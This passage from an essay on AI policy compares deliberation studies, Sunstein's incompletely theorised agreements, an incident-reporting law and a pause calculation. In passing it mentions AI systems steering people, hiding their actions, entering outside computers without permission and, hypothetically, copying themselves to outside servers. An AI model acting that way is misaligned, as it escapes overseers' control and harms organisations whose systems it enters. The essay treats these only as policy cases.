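Reflecting before a discussion may also make people more likely to change their opinions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people reflected with an AI system before discussing a policy in a group. The policies concerned facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid and federal funding for public broadcasting. Of those who reflected with the AI, 30.1% changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who used a static version of the exercise and 17.4% of a control group. Only 13.8% of the AI group moved between supporting, opposing and being neutral, but this was about twice the share in the control group.

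The researchers acknowledge that these changes could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI. Steering would be especially awkward for AI policy, because the company that supplies the AI may have an interest in the answer.

*Frame Reflection Lab* (van der Meij, Heltzel and colleagues, 2018) describes 90-minute workshops in which students came closer to frame reflection. They discussed synthetic biology, the design of new biological products and systems. The students watched videos of four semi-fictional characters. One saw the field as a toolbox for solving the world's problems, and another saw it as a danger that needed laws. In small groups, the students worked out why the characters disagreed, using pairs of cards such as "minimize risks" and "accept risks", and then discussed how society should guide the field.

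Van der Meij and colleagues analysed 12 group conversations and 158 short exit surveys, and found that the students' views had converged somewhat while they remained open to differences. The method looks easy to adapt to AI. But the students were examining invented people's frames and had little to lose by changing their own, so we can infer little from the results about how Yudkowsky and Andreessen would respond to the cards.

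Deliberative polls study ordinary citizens on a larger scale. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, then survey them again. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants in each country accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. This result is useful for product design, where people can compromise by adding a condition, but it is little evidence of whether deliberation would bring people together on extinction.

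Some researchers now use the results of deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI systems. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had participants discuss a policy with a chatbot, while a control group chatted with one about travel. It then compared changes in participants' attitudes with those in earlier deliberative polls, to see whether talking to an AI moved people in the same direction as talking to fellow citizens. Six of the twelve topics were about relations between people and chatbots. The comparison makes sense to anyone who trusts deliberation to improve opinions. But someone who thinks the polls' briefing materials left out the main danger, or the main benefit, would reject the standard, so the lack of a neutral position is a problem here too.

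### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

The joint article's policy points suggest a less demanding aim than changing frames. In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it is useful to humans, another because animals have rights, and a third because God created it, but all three can vote for the same law. Pinker and Alexander's shared support for regulation somewhat resembles such an agreement.

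Sunstein thought such agreements had moral advantages as well as practical ones. People who lose a particular decision do not have to hear that their deepest beliefs are wrong, and the two sides can go on living together. He contrasted this with agreement on an abstract principle whose meaning remains in dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but this does not help them agree on whether abortion is murder.

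Attempts to find common ground on AI can go wrong by becoming too abstract. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: a way for humans and AI to coexist that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough stability among rival powers to build such an arrangement. They hope to direct polarised debates towards concrete strategies. The goals are reasonable, but Andreessen and Yudkowsky could both endorse meaningful human agency and still disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence protects or destroys it. Sunstein's approach would start with a particular rule.

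### A test case: reporting incidents

Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents to a public agency within three days. People in all three frames could support it, but they would want different things from it.

| Frame | Reason to support reporting | Incidents that matter most | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | It may reveal dangerous tendencies while systems are still weak enough to correct | An agent hides what it is doing or seeks access it was not given, even if nobody is hurt | The company stops until it understands the cause |
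| **Acceleration** | Evidence of real harm can replace speculation, and reporting causes less delay than licensing | A system injures people or damages property | The company fixes the fault and carries on |
| **Normal technology** | Other organisations can learn which weaknesses to repair | A failure that could happen elsewhere | The agency warns others and helps them to recover |

The joint article supports reporting and whistleblower protection, which covers the first and last rows. Accelerationists could consistently give the reason attributed to them, since they ask for specific evidence before anyone restricts AI. Many would still suspect that a reporting agency would grow into a licensing agency. Garry Tan's concern about the cost of rules for small companies would also remain, although the law could exempt those companies.

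The different reasons start to matter when someone has to define an incident. A law that covered only deaths and large financial losses would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, so risk advocates would lose the reports they most want. If the law covered every instance of deception or cheating, companies would have to report thousands of results from tests they designed to provoke such behaviour. Accelerationists would reasonably object that this burdens safety research.

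A workable compromise might cover any serious harm and any case where an AI system enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach would both count. A risk advocate could see them as losses of control, and a normal-technology researcher could see them as security failures. An accelerationist could accept that a company should admit to breaking into someone else's property. They would not need to agree on how to describe the event beyond the facts in the report.

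Outside evaluation can attract support from the same mix of people. Risk advocates want evaluators to look for dangerous abilities, while people who see AI as a normal technology want them to test whether products work and are secure. An accelerationist might accept evaluators as an alternative to government licences. Like Alton Park's advisory panel, outside evaluation lets people check a company without first deciding whether to trust it. The coalition becomes fragile if evaluators gain the power to stop a release, because its members would then have to agree on how much danger justifies a delay.

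### Why a pause is different

Reporting imposes a small enough burden that each side can support it for its own reasons, whereas a pause imposes a large one that only some frames can justify. The earlier calculation of lives lost to delay, which assumes that AI would halve annual deaths and counts only people now alive, illustrates the difference. On those assumptions, a week's delay would lead to about 580,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many lives as were lost, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points. A year's pause would have to lower it by about 0.37 points.

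At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the median sceptic put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. For simplicity, this paragraph treats every such catastrophe as extinction.

| | Share of the risk that a week's delay must remove | Share that a year's pause must remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptic (0.12%)** | About 6% | About 305%, which is impossible |
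| **Concerned participant (20%)** | About 0.04% | About 1.8% |

So the sceptic could accept a safety check that delayed AI by a week, if it was reasonably effective. By the same reasoning, a year-long pause could not be worthwhile, because it would have to remove three times as much risk as the sceptic thinks exists. The concerned participant could support both the check and the pause. Some sceptics might still accept a pause for other reasons, such as giving workers time to adapt or counting future generations, but those reasons would have to outweigh the lives in the calculation.

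People who see AI as a normal technology have a further objection. If hospitals and regulators are what delay the benefits, a pause in training might lead to fewer deaths than accelerationists fear. But a pause would also do little to prepare those institutions, and Kapoor and colleagues would rather spend the effort on resilience. They could oppose a pause, as accelerationists do, and still reject the accelerationists' whole account of what would be lost.

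An agreement that leaves out its reasons also gives little guidance when something unexpected happens. Suppose a company reports that one of its systems copied itself to outside servers and that engineers deleted every copy within an hour. The law has worked as everyone intended by giving the agency an accurate report. A risk advocate would want the company to stop training, because the next system might hide its copies better. An accelerationist would point out that the engineers succeeded, and a normal-technology researcher would ask how the system got into the servers. The agency would have to choose among these responses without guidance from the agreement to report incidents.
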